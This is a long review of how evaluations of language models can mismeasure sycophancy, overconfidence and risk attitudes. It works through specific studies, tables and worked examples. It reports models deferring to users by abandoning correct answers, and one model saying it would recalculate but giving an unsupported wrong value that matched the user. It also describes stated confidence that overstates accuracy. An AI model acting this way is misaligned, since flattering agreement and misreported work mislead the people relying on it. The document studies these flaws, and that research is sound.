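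In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that SycEval's early objections always name an answer, because the model has not answered yet. At the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths, the later objections only tell the model that it is wrong. The researchers added a later objection that names an answer, to vary naming and timing separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of replies that matched the user's answer.

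| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five tests, early objections had less influence than later ones when both versions named an answer, the opposite of SycEval's result. For Llama's free-text answers, the original comparison combines the effect of naming an answer (+26.8 points) with the effect of timing (−14.4 points), so early objections wrongly appear to add 12.4 points.

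The free-text figures combine all four strengths. At the mildest strength, naming an answer raised Llama's rate by 49.5 points. At the two highest strengths, where SycEval's later objection already names an answer, the version that added one made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the increase came from naming an answer rather than from some other feature of the new prompt.

A model can follow the user without being sycophantic, because the user is sometimes right. In Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice test, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 2.0% to 1.0% when the user named a wrong one. When the user named the right answer, the share of errors the model corrected rose from 13.8% to 42.4%. The whole 14-point effect in that model therefore came from corrected errors.

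The measure also exaggerates the effect of naming an option. If the user says only that the answer is wrong, a model may give in by switching to an option the user did not have in mind, which the measure does not count as following. In Llama's multiple-choice test, counting every change between right and wrong gives an increase of about 41 points instead of 49.

### Format instructions and the most probable answer

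Gupta and colleagues also took an instruction to reply with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. Caving rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, though the 36 questions and the user's arguments stayed the same.

This result is less certain than the one about naming. The two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording, and the difference between the models (p = 0.0059) is not significant after the strictest correction for the paper's 41 comparisons. A cleaner test moved a sentence asking for a concise answer without changing its wording. In free text, this lowered Llama's rate of following by 5.1 points and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. Nearly all of Llama's change came from right answers, which it abandoned 42.8% of the time instead of 54.7%.

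Short replies did not consistently make the models cave less often. When the objection included an instruction to reply with only a letter, Llama caved in 80.1% of its multiple-choice replies, compared with 59.5% without the instruction. Qwen2.5-3B caved less often with the instruction (33.2%) than without it (43.3%). All the models in this audit are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in leading models.

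Greedy decoding, which records only the most probable answer, can completely hide how often a model gives in to the user. If a model gives in on 20% of samples for every question, greedy decoding will show a rate of 0%. Gupta and colleagues therefore sampled 20 replies per question and averaged them.

### Agreeing with whoever speaks last

In many tests the user's opinion is the last thing the model reads before it answers, so a preference for the later claim can look like agreement with the user. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, separated the two. They described a bet between the user and a friend about a factual question and asked who won. The user was right in half the cases and spoke first in half, so an unbiased model would name the user 50% of the time. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many percentage points above or below 50% each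 model was.

| Model | User speaks first | User speaks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.8 | +11.5 | +6.1 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Mistral Large | −7.5 | −2.0 | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −8.2 | −5.7 | −6.9 |

An evaluator who always put the user last would find Gemini clearly sycophantic, while one who always put the user first would find almost no sycophancy. Ben Natan and Tsur say that the two biases amplify each other, but the figures would be the same if the biases were simply additive.

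Claude and Mistral favoured the friend over the user in the bet. This preference disappeared in a separate test without a bet, which compared how often models said "yes" to "Am I right?" and to "Is my friend right?". The researchers suggest that the two models overcompensate when agreeing with the user would make someone else lose money or standing.

The answer format could explain this more simply. The prompts balanced the order of the claims but always listed the answer "You" before "Friend". A bias toward the word "Friend", or toward the last option, would therefore look like a preference for the friend. That apparent preference would vanish in the second test, where the answers were "Yes" and "No". The same bias would make Gemini and GPT-4o appear less sycophantic than they are. Swapping the two answers in half the prompts would test for a bias toward the last option, and using neutral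 labels would test for a bias toward the word.

The paper also overstates the statistical significance of its results. It treats 50 repeats of each prompt as independent, although the temperature was zero and most repeats probably gave the same answer.

### When the user's rating is at the end of the scale

If a model's initial rating is already near the user's end of the scale, it can move only slightly closer to the user's view, so a small shift doesn't necessarily show that the model resists user pressure.

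Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, tested three versions of GPT-5.4 with moral ratings from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable). The user proposed a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5, and the researchers measured how much closer the model's rating came to the proposal:

movement = |baseline − proposal| − |new rating − proposal|

Proposals of −5 moved the ratings in most moral domains, while proposals of +5 had no significant effect in any. A lack of room on the scale can't explain this asymmetry, because most baselines were negative and had more room to rise than to fall. On questions of fairness, for example, the largest model's baseline rating was −3.43. The rating moved 1.22 of the 1.57 points available towards −5, but only 0.02 of the 8.43 points available towards +5.

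The end of the scale hid part of the negative effect. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, started at −4.19 on fairness and fell to −5, the lowest possible rating, so there is no way to tell how much further it would have gone. Its movement of 0.81 points is smaller than the largest model's 1.22, which makes Nano look more resistant, but it looks less resistant when movement is measured as a share of the room each model had left on the scale.

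Distance may also explain the asymmetry, though one result counts against it. A proposal of +5 is far from a baseline of −3.43, and a model might reasonably dismiss a claim so different from its own assessment. But on questions about authority, GPT-5.4 Mini's average baseline was 0.32, about equally far from both extremes, and its rating still moved 3.77 points towards a proposal of −5 and only 0.07 towards a proposal of +5. This result covers only five scenarios, but it suggests that the model responded more to condemnation than to approval.

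It is less clear that the model was agreeing with the user. When the user called an action "not ok" and proposed −2, Nano's average fairness rating rose from −4.19 to −2.12. The rating became milder despite the user's criticism because the proposed number was milder than Nano's own. Nano may have been deferring to the user, or its rating may have shifted towards −2 just because that number was in the prompt. Graders' scores shifted towards an irrelevant earlier score in the experiment of Kapetanovic and colleagues. A control could include the same number without presenting it as anyone's opinion.

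### Evidence of real deference

Some sycophancy remains after these corrections. The best evidence in SycoLens comes from accounts on which a model gave the same verdict in all 21 trial draws. Claude Sonnet 5 flipped its verdict on these accounts 17.5 points more often with an opposing opinion than in the matched control. For the three models that opinions moved most, such accounts contributed about half the total effect.

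In one account, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 draws, and again in the control. When the user said they were fairly confident that it was wrong, the model changed its verdict to "wrong".

A model that gives the same verdict 21 times might still sometimes give the other one. It could do so up to 13% of the time and still produce 21 matching verdicts one time in twenty. But the control had the same underlying variation, so random error alone can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

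With the same method, an opposing opinion had practically no effect on Claude Opus 5's verdicts, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. If the procedure itself forced models to change their answers, these two should have changed theirs as well.

In the tests by De Marez and colleagues, every kind of pressure that endorsed the false answer produced flips, at rates from 17% to 55%. Statements that mentioned the user's profession or offered a reward, but endorsed no answer, produced flips less than 1% of the time. Extra text and a social setting were therefore not enough to produce the higher rates. The comparison does not show whether models were responding to the endorsement or only to the repetition of the false answer in the prompt.

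If flips come from deference, we might expect a more confident user to cause more of them. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, in *Ask don't tell*, found that sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and was higher when the user made a statement than when they asked a question. De Marez and colleagues also found a steady rise, from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. But in SycoLens, a hesitant opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 35.6 points and a certain one by only 10.8.

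### Correction, rational updating and deference

Even when a user's objection clearly causes a model to change its answer, the change isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the objection can prompt the model to find its own mistake. The arithmetic questions in SycoLens have known answers, so Huang and Zhang could tell whether a model had corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to the objection by checking its answer. It showed new calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70–91% after four of the six polite objections. Most of the replies with new calculations ended with the correct answer. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, the model changed its wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than its right ones.

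Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones in response to the same opinion. When its reply showed no new calculation, it switched to the user's view 98% of the time. In one case it wrote that it would recalculate, but showed no working and gave a new wrong value that fitted the user's view.

When the correct answer is uncertain, the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and B 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. The user says B, and users are right 80% of the time on such questions. The user is then four times as likely to say B if B is correct as if A is. Dividing 1.5 by 4 gives odds of 0.375 to 1, or a 27% chance for A, so a rational model should change its answer to B. If users are right only half the time, it should keep answering A.

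In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this kind of updating from deference. Models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three versions of the prompt. The first contained no opinion. In the second, someone other than the user believed the outcome would occur, and in the third, the user believed it. The difference between the estimates in the last two versions measures the extra weight the model gives to the user's opinion.

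All six models gave an opinion more weight when it was the user's than when it was a third person's. The increase in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, or about 2 to 26 percentage points starting from 50%. In GPT-4o-mini, about four-fifths of the total shift appeared even when the opinion was a third person's, so comparing the user's opinion with no opinion would have greatly overstated the model's deference to the user. Repetition of the claim in the prompt can't explain the remaining difference, because both versions of the prompt contain the same claim.

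The remaining difference could be partly rational if the model assumes that the user knows more about the situation than a stranger does. The prompts gave no information about how reliable either person was.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion made the models less rational. They asked each model for its initial probability of the outcome *X* and for the probability of a piece of evidence *E* with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence:

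P(*X* given *E*) = P(*E* given *X*) · P(*X*) / [P(*E* given *X*) · P(*X*) + P(*E* given not *X*) · P(not *X*)]

They report that the user's opinion increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The first result was guaranteed, because it covers only cases in which an estimate that was already too high rose further. Across all cases, when the models stated each probability once, the error grew significantly only for the two smallest models.

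The formula also does not treat the user's opinion as evidence. A model that gave a well-informed user's opinion the right weight would move away from the calculated probability, and the method would count this as an error.

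## Apparent overconfidence

The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. It can be positive even when a respondent's judgement is sound. Psychologists identified several reasons for this during a long dispute over whether people are overconfident.

### The dispute over human overconfidence

In the standard experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions with two options and state their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. They tend to look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Many researchers blamed faulty reasoning, such as searching memory only for evidence that supports the chosen answer. Juslin and colleagues replied that three statistical artefacts could produce the same pattern.

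The ends of a confidence scale can make people look overconfident or underconfident when they aren't. On a scale from 50% to 100%, mean confidence can't fall below 50%, so a person who gets half the answers right can't look underconfident. It can't exceed 100%, so a person who gets every answer right can't look overconfident. Random errors in stating confidence can therefore make the first person look only overconfident and the second only underconfident. Suppose someone knows they are guessing and states their confidence 10 points too high or too low, equally often. The scale has no 40%, so they report 50% or 60%, average 55%, and look 5 points overconfident. Someone who knows every answer and makes the same errors reports 90% or 100% and looks 5 points underconfident.

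Another artefact, linear dependency, arises when researchers compare the overconfidence score with the proportion correct, because the score is calculated as confidence minus the proportion correct. Suppose two people both state 75% confidence and get 75% right in the long run. On one short test, the first is lucky and gets 80%, while the second gets 70%. Their scores are −5 and +5, so the person with the worse result looks overconfident.

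Regression occurs because confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated. If researchers select the tests with the lowest accuracy, confidence on those tests is usually less extreme than accuracy, which gives a positive overconfidence score. Measurement error causes some of this. The rest can be a real tendency for confidence to fall less than accuracy as tests get harder, though Juslin and colleagues doubt that this tendency shows a bias in reasoning.

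They corrected 17 of their own data sets for the first two artefacts. To remove linear dependency, they estimated accuracy from one half of the questions and overconfidence from the other half. The table shows how much the score changed for each additional point of accuracy.

| Correction | Change in score per point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Scale ends | −0.41 |
| Linear dependency | −0.42 |
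| Both | −0.20 |

The last figure is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so a moderate hard-easy effect could remain, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

The choice of questions also mattered. In 95 data sets where researchers selected the questions deliberately or by an unspecified method, people averaged 73% confidence and 64% accuracy. In 35 data sets where researchers drew the questions at random from a defined set, such as all countries, confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 72%. Selected questions may include too many surprising facts, on which sensible guesses fail. Difficulty explained only part of the difference. Among hard tests matched at 65% accuracy, confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones.

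### Why good judges can look miscalibrated

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. Across a series of tests, it appears whenever

SD of mean confidence × correlation of confidence with accuracy < SD of accuracy

where SD is the standard deviation between tests. For someone who states confidence at random, the correlation is zero, so the effect always appears. It also appears for a perfect judge. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on each of ten questions and says so every time. If the judge gets eight right, the score is −10 points, and if the judge gets six right, it is +10.

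Merkle then considered judges between these extremes. If their true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect appears as long as the variance of the error in their stated confidence is below 0.167. Estimates of this variance for people range from 0.015 to 0.03. The calculation assumes that tests differ in difficulty only by chance. When difficulty differs by more than chance and each test has many questions, a perfect judge's confidence changes with difficulty and the effect almost disappears.

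In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020) questions whether miscalibration shows irrationality. Dorst describes an urn with 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin at random and toss it 100 times. A rational person gives each toss a 60% chance of heads, but the result will be 100 heads or none, so this person will be badly miscalibrated in either case.

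The choice of questions can also make a rational respondent look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. An evaluator who wants a harder benchmark then discards 60 of the questions it answered correctly. The model now gets 20 of 40 right with the same confidence, so its measured overconfidence rises from 0 to 30 percentage points. Dorst proposes predicting how a rational respondent would score on a given test and comparing real respondents with that prediction instead of with perfect calibration.

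### Calibration and ranking

Studies of language models usually report two other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total number. ECE does not measure the direction of the gap, so a high value can mean overconfidence or underconfidence.

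AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and poorly on the other. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is about 0.19.

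### The design of the confidence scale

Dai and Wang tested whether the rating scale affects how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They varied the number of steps (0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100), raised the lower end of the 0–100 scale to 20, 40 or 60, and tried irregular ranges such as 14–86. They defined the lower end as no confidence and the upper end as absolute certainty in every prompt, and converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

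Their main measure was meta-d′, from signal detection theory. They call a rating above a cut-off "high" and compute

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers rated high) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers rated high)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Meta-d′ is about 1 if a model gives high ratings to 84% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and 0 if the two shares are equal. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, a similar measure for the task itself, gives an efficiency ratio that adjusts for question difficulty.

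All seven models in this comparison had a higher ratio on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-3-8B from 0.71 to 0.79. Dai and Wang suggest that a coarse scale loses information, while a fine one gives the model more opportunities to default to a familiar round number.

The comparison with the coarsest scales is less fair than it looks. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top rating exceeds either cut-off, while on the 0–20 scale a rating of 19 also exceeds 0.9. The cut-offs fall in nearly the same places on the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, so the advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 is better supported.

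The 0–20 scale also had the lowest ECE, but this result depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. On a general-knowledge benchmark, with confidence groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each group, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048. The same change reduced the 0–20 scale's advantage for Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.033 to 0.003. There is therefore little evidence that the 0–20 scale makes models less overconfident, although it may help separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

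Raising the lower end of the scale to 60 reduced the efficiency ratio of all six models tested, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.92 to 0.69. It can also change the overconfidence score of a model whose answers don't change with the scale. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always writes 95. Its overconfidence score is 15 points on the 0–100 scale but 7.5 points on the 60–100 scale, where 95 converts to (95 − 60)/40 = 87.5%.

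Models preferred round numbers even where few were available. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers (19%) are multiples of five, but multiples of five made up at least 58% of every model's answers. Up to 21% of the answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because they are common in training text. The token probabilities show the same preference but can't establish its origin.

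### When answers share a few values

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) examined how this clustering affects the metrics. Across four text-classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of the confidence ratings from the open model Qwen3-32B. Averaging several ratings per question still left this share at 45%. On one sentiment task, the model used only eight values, and more than half its ratings were exactly 95%.

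This clustering makes the ratings less useful. A company might want to accept a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person. On the sentiment task, setting aside the least confident 23.6% left answers that were 97.9% correct. To reach 98%, the company would have to set aside 39.7%, because the next group of answers all had the same rating.

Clustering can also reverse a ranking of methods. One common metric, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the evaluator rejects answers in order from least to most confident. By convention, accuracy is 100% once all answers are rejected. Suppose 80% of the answers share the top rating and 70% of those are right. The evaluator can keep or reject them only as a group, so accuracy stays at 70% until none are left. Some software instead draws a straight line from 70% to 100%, which gives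 the method an average accuracy of 85% over that part of the curve.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found this error in published code. It most affected a method that queries the model four times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. This method scored 0.808 and ranked first of five with straight lines, but scored 0.683 and ranked last with steps.

Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits the model could have written:

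confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

If the tens digit is 9 with 70% probability and 8 with 30%, and the units digit is 5 with 60% and 0 with 40%, the confidence is 87 + 3 = 90%. The formula treats the digits as independent, which can cause errors. For example, a model divided equally between 89 and 90 has an average tens digit of 8.5. If it writes 90, the units digit is 0 and the formula gives 85%.

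The remedy spread the ratings over hundreds of values. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736 and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670, but ECE barely changed (0.235 to 0.234). Recording one number instead of the whole distribution was therefore not the main cause of the miscalibration. The model may still favour high round numbers, because that preference would also affect the digit probabilities.

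ECE alone would also have been a poor guide to which ratings were useful. Random confidence values had a slightly better ECE (0.223) than the model's own ratings, even though their AUROC was no better than chance.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Kim and Kang showed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) that confidence taken from token probabilities depends heavily on the text before the answer. They tested five open models on each of four question sets. For each question, they kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grading fixed, and changed only the prompt in which they measured the token score. This score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so an answer with two tokens at 90% and 40% scores 60%.

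| | After the bare question | After the prompt that asks for a guess and a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Combinations where it was below accuracy | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| AUROC of token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Most of these models appear underconfident with the bare question, but all of them appear overconfident with the longer prompt. The prompt also determined whether stated confidence or the token score ranked the answers better on average. The measure with the lower ECE changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations.

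The bare question may produce low scores because the model is about to write a full sentence, such as "The capital is Canberra", which makes "Canberra" an unlikely first word. Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation, since asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence produced most of the change in AUROC.

The longer prompt also biases the token score. Kim and Kang generated the answers with this prompt by always picking the most probable token, so the token score after that prompt is measured on answers chosen for being probable. They compared these answers with others that the same models gave under a different prompt. The answers from the longer prompt scored 0.187 higher when both sets were scored after that prompt, but the two sets differed by only 0.008 when scored after the bare question.

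When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models' stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it was biased towards the models' own wrong answers.

### Rating one answer at a time

A single confidence rating leaves out how likely the alternative answers are. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list the possible answers and give each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Open questions also had the option "None of the above". On those questions, GPT-4.1's expected calibration error fell from 0.277 with a single rating to 0.100, while its accuracy stayed at 67%. The error of the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 0.630 to 0.331, which is still large.

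Part of the improvement comes from simply dividing the ratings by their total. If a model rates one answer 90% and another 60%, this reduces the first to 60%, although the model's original ratings have not changed. In a version of the multiple-choice test without the 100% rule, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.223. Dividing its ratings by their total afterwards reduced this to 0.109 and raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750. Lowering every rating by the same proportion would not have changed AUROC, so the ratings of the alternatives contained information about which answers were wrong.

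The usual format also asks for confidence after the model has written its answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that separate requests for the answer and the confidence significantly reduced overconfidence and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty. GPT-4o's confidence was still less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how seeing their earlier answer affects models. They asked models questions with two options, such as the latitude of a city, and then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and it included advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. They measured confidence from the probabilities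 of the two option letters, after rescaling them to match accuracy as closely as possible.

Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although this added no evidence about the question.

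Opposing advice had the reverse effect, lowering confidence by more than Bayes' rule predicts. The comparison with Bayes' rule matters because confidence near 100% has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a model is 90% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Agreement should raise its confidence to about 95%, a gain of 5 points, and disagreement should lower it to 79%, a loss of 11. An evaluator who compared only the raw changes would wrongly conclude that a perfectly rational model was too sensitive to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues divided each change by the change Bayes' rule predicts, and the models still gave too much weight to disagreement.

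Kumaran and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) describe these as two competing biases. A model can therefore look overconfident in a test that leaves its answer in view and underconfident in one that challenges that answer.

### How much the ends of the scale can explain

Because confidence ratings can't go below 0% or above 100%, random error pulls their average towards 50%. This effect can explain apparent overconfidence only on hard tests. On easy tests, it usually makes a calibrated model look underconfident.

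In *Beyond Confidence*, the twelve models' scores ranged from −2.5 to +40.8 points on standard tasks and from +19.6 to +62.9 on hard ones. Random errors in people's confidence have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and Potash's largest estimate for models is similar near the middle of the scale. Errors of that size could add at most 5.6 points under clipping and about 11 under truncation, which leaves more than 8 points of even the lowest hard-task score unexplained. To produce that score, the errors would need a standard deviation of at least 49 points under clipping or about 25 under truncation.

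Four of the models scored above +50 on the hard tasks, which is more than random error of any size can explain. Larger symmetrical errors pull the average rating closer to the middle of the scale but never past it, so they can add at most 50 points.

The size test covers only random error. A model that rarely writes a number below 50 is in effect using a shorter scale. If it gets 20% of the answers right, its overconfidence score will be about +30 points or more, even if its ratings contain no random error.

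### Tests that control for difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that avoids linear dependency. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for each prediction, so luck doesn't affect the measured accuracy.

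On the hardest questions, which allow an error of only one year, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 34.2% confidence, while the true probability was 9.6%. If the confidence ratings had errors of 14 points, clipping would account for about 2 points of this 24.6-point gap, and truncation for about 6.

Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. This slope is 0 for a model that predicts as well as possible and states the true probability, and about 1 for a model whose confidence ignores difficulty. LifeEval can therefore distinguish these two models, whereas Merkle showed that an ordinary hard-easy effect can't.

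| Models | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |

Clipping with errors of 14 points would produce a slope of about 0.06. That is enough to explain the slope for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (0.05) but not for Claude Haiku 3 (0.996), whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Rounding doesn't explain the difference between models either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave round numbers 90% of the time and had a slope of 0.18, while GPT-4o always did and had a slope of 0.60.

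Another test in the same study shows how a directional bias can count as overconfidence. The models rated answers supplied by the researchers, about 52% of which were correct. The score was the mean rating minus 52%, so a model that tends to call any supplied answer correct would score as overconfident. Asking for the probability that each answer is wrong would reveal this tendency.

Comparing models with people who are equally accurate is another way to control for difficulty. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on reasoning problems with known solutions, and all five overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models but far less overconfident. Since accuracy was similar, the hard-easy effect can't explain this difference.

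In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models, which privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each round. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should average 50, the middle of the scale. Clipping at the ends of the scale would leave that average unchanged if the errors are equally large near both ends, because it would raise low ratings as much as it lowered high ones. Clipping therefore can't explain why both sides expect to win, though a habit of writing high numbers could.

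There is good evidence of such a habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to maths problems. Their stated confidence was also mostly high when their answers were wrong.

The habit persisted after the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for accurate confidence. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. This kind of training adjusts the probability of each number roughly in proportion to how often the model already writes it, so the probabilities of numbers it almost never writes hardly change. Calibration improved when the researchers trained the model on examples that used the whole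 range of confidence values before training it with the reward.

The habit makes the model's stated numerical confidence misleading to anyone who relies on it, but it doesn't show that the model would be equally overconfident in other formats. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* expressed false certainty far less often in words than in numbers.

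## Apparent risk-seeking and risk aversion

Questions about risk preferences have no right answers, so evaluators compare a gamble's expected value with its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount the model values as much as the gamble. A gap between the two can reflect the model's risk preferences, but it can also come from errors in valuing the gamble or from the answer options the evaluator offers.

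### Errors limited by the gamble's prizes

People often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice. In three experiments Blavatskyy cites, roughly a quarter to a third of preferences reversed. Blavatskyy's theory keeps expected utility, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, and adds a random error to the value of each gamble. An error of a given size is equally likely to raise or lower the value, as long as both are possible. No error can raise a gamble's value above that of its best outcome or lower it below that of its worst, because someone might then choose a lottery ticket over the jackpot itself.

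Suppose a risk-neutral respondent is equally likely to value a gamble $10 too high or $10 too low, and clipping keeps every value between the gamble's worst and best outcomes. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, so the two possible valuations are $15 and $0 (clipped from −$5). These average $7.50, which makes the respondent look risk-seeking. A 95% chance of $100 has an expected value of $95, so the valuations are $85 and $100 (clipped from $105). These average $92.50, which makes the same respondent look risk-averse.

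The pattern reverses for losses. A 5% risk of losing $100 is worth −$5, but the valuations of −$15 and $0 average −$7.50, so the respondent would pay too much for insurance. People tend to take risks on unlikely gains and likely losses, and to avoid them on likely gains and unlikely losses. The best-known explanation, cumulative prospect theory, assumes that people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. Blavatskyy's theory fitted the data from ten well-known experiments at least as well.

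Blavatskyy's model truncates errors, excluding any that would push an answer below $0, so answers don't pile up at exactly $0 as they would with clipping. The difference between truncating and clipping matters most when the evaluator records choices instead of prices. The table shows a gamble with a 5% chance of $100, where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10.

| | Clipped errors | Truncated errors |
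|---|---|---|
| Average valuation | $7 | $10 |
| Sure sum that the respondent prefers half the time | $5 | $9 |

Clipping turns a valuation of −$5 into $0, but both are below a sure $5, so the choice stays the same. Truncation removes negative valuations, which makes high ones more common and changes choices as well as prices. Asking for choices instead of prices therefore protects an evaluation against the effects of clipping but not those of truncation.

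Gambles with two equally likely outcomes protect against both. The expected utility of such a gamble is exactly halfway between the utilities of its outcomes, so errors can go equally far in either direction, whatever the respondent's attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles of this kind in their risk benchmark. As they acknowledge, this means the benchmark doesn't test how models treat a very small chance of an extreme outcome, and such cases may matter most for safety.

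Errors can also look like a special preference for certainty. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second pair is the first with the same 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. In Blavatskyy's theory, people make no errors about a sure sum, but errors tend to lower the value they place on the first gamble if its expected utility is close to that of its best prize. This gives the sure $1 million an advantage that neither option has in the second pair.

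### The sure amounts on offer

The limits in Blavatskyy's theory come from the gamble, so they apply even when a respondent can write any number. A response format can impose narrower limits. Suppose an evaluator wants the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 and offers sure amounts from $40 to $60 as alternatives to the gamble. A model that values the gamble at $30 chooses every sure amount, and the evaluator learns only that its certainty equivalent is below $40. Recording it as $40 would halve the model's apparent risk aversion, because $40 is $10 below the gamble's expected value of $50, while $30 is $20 below.

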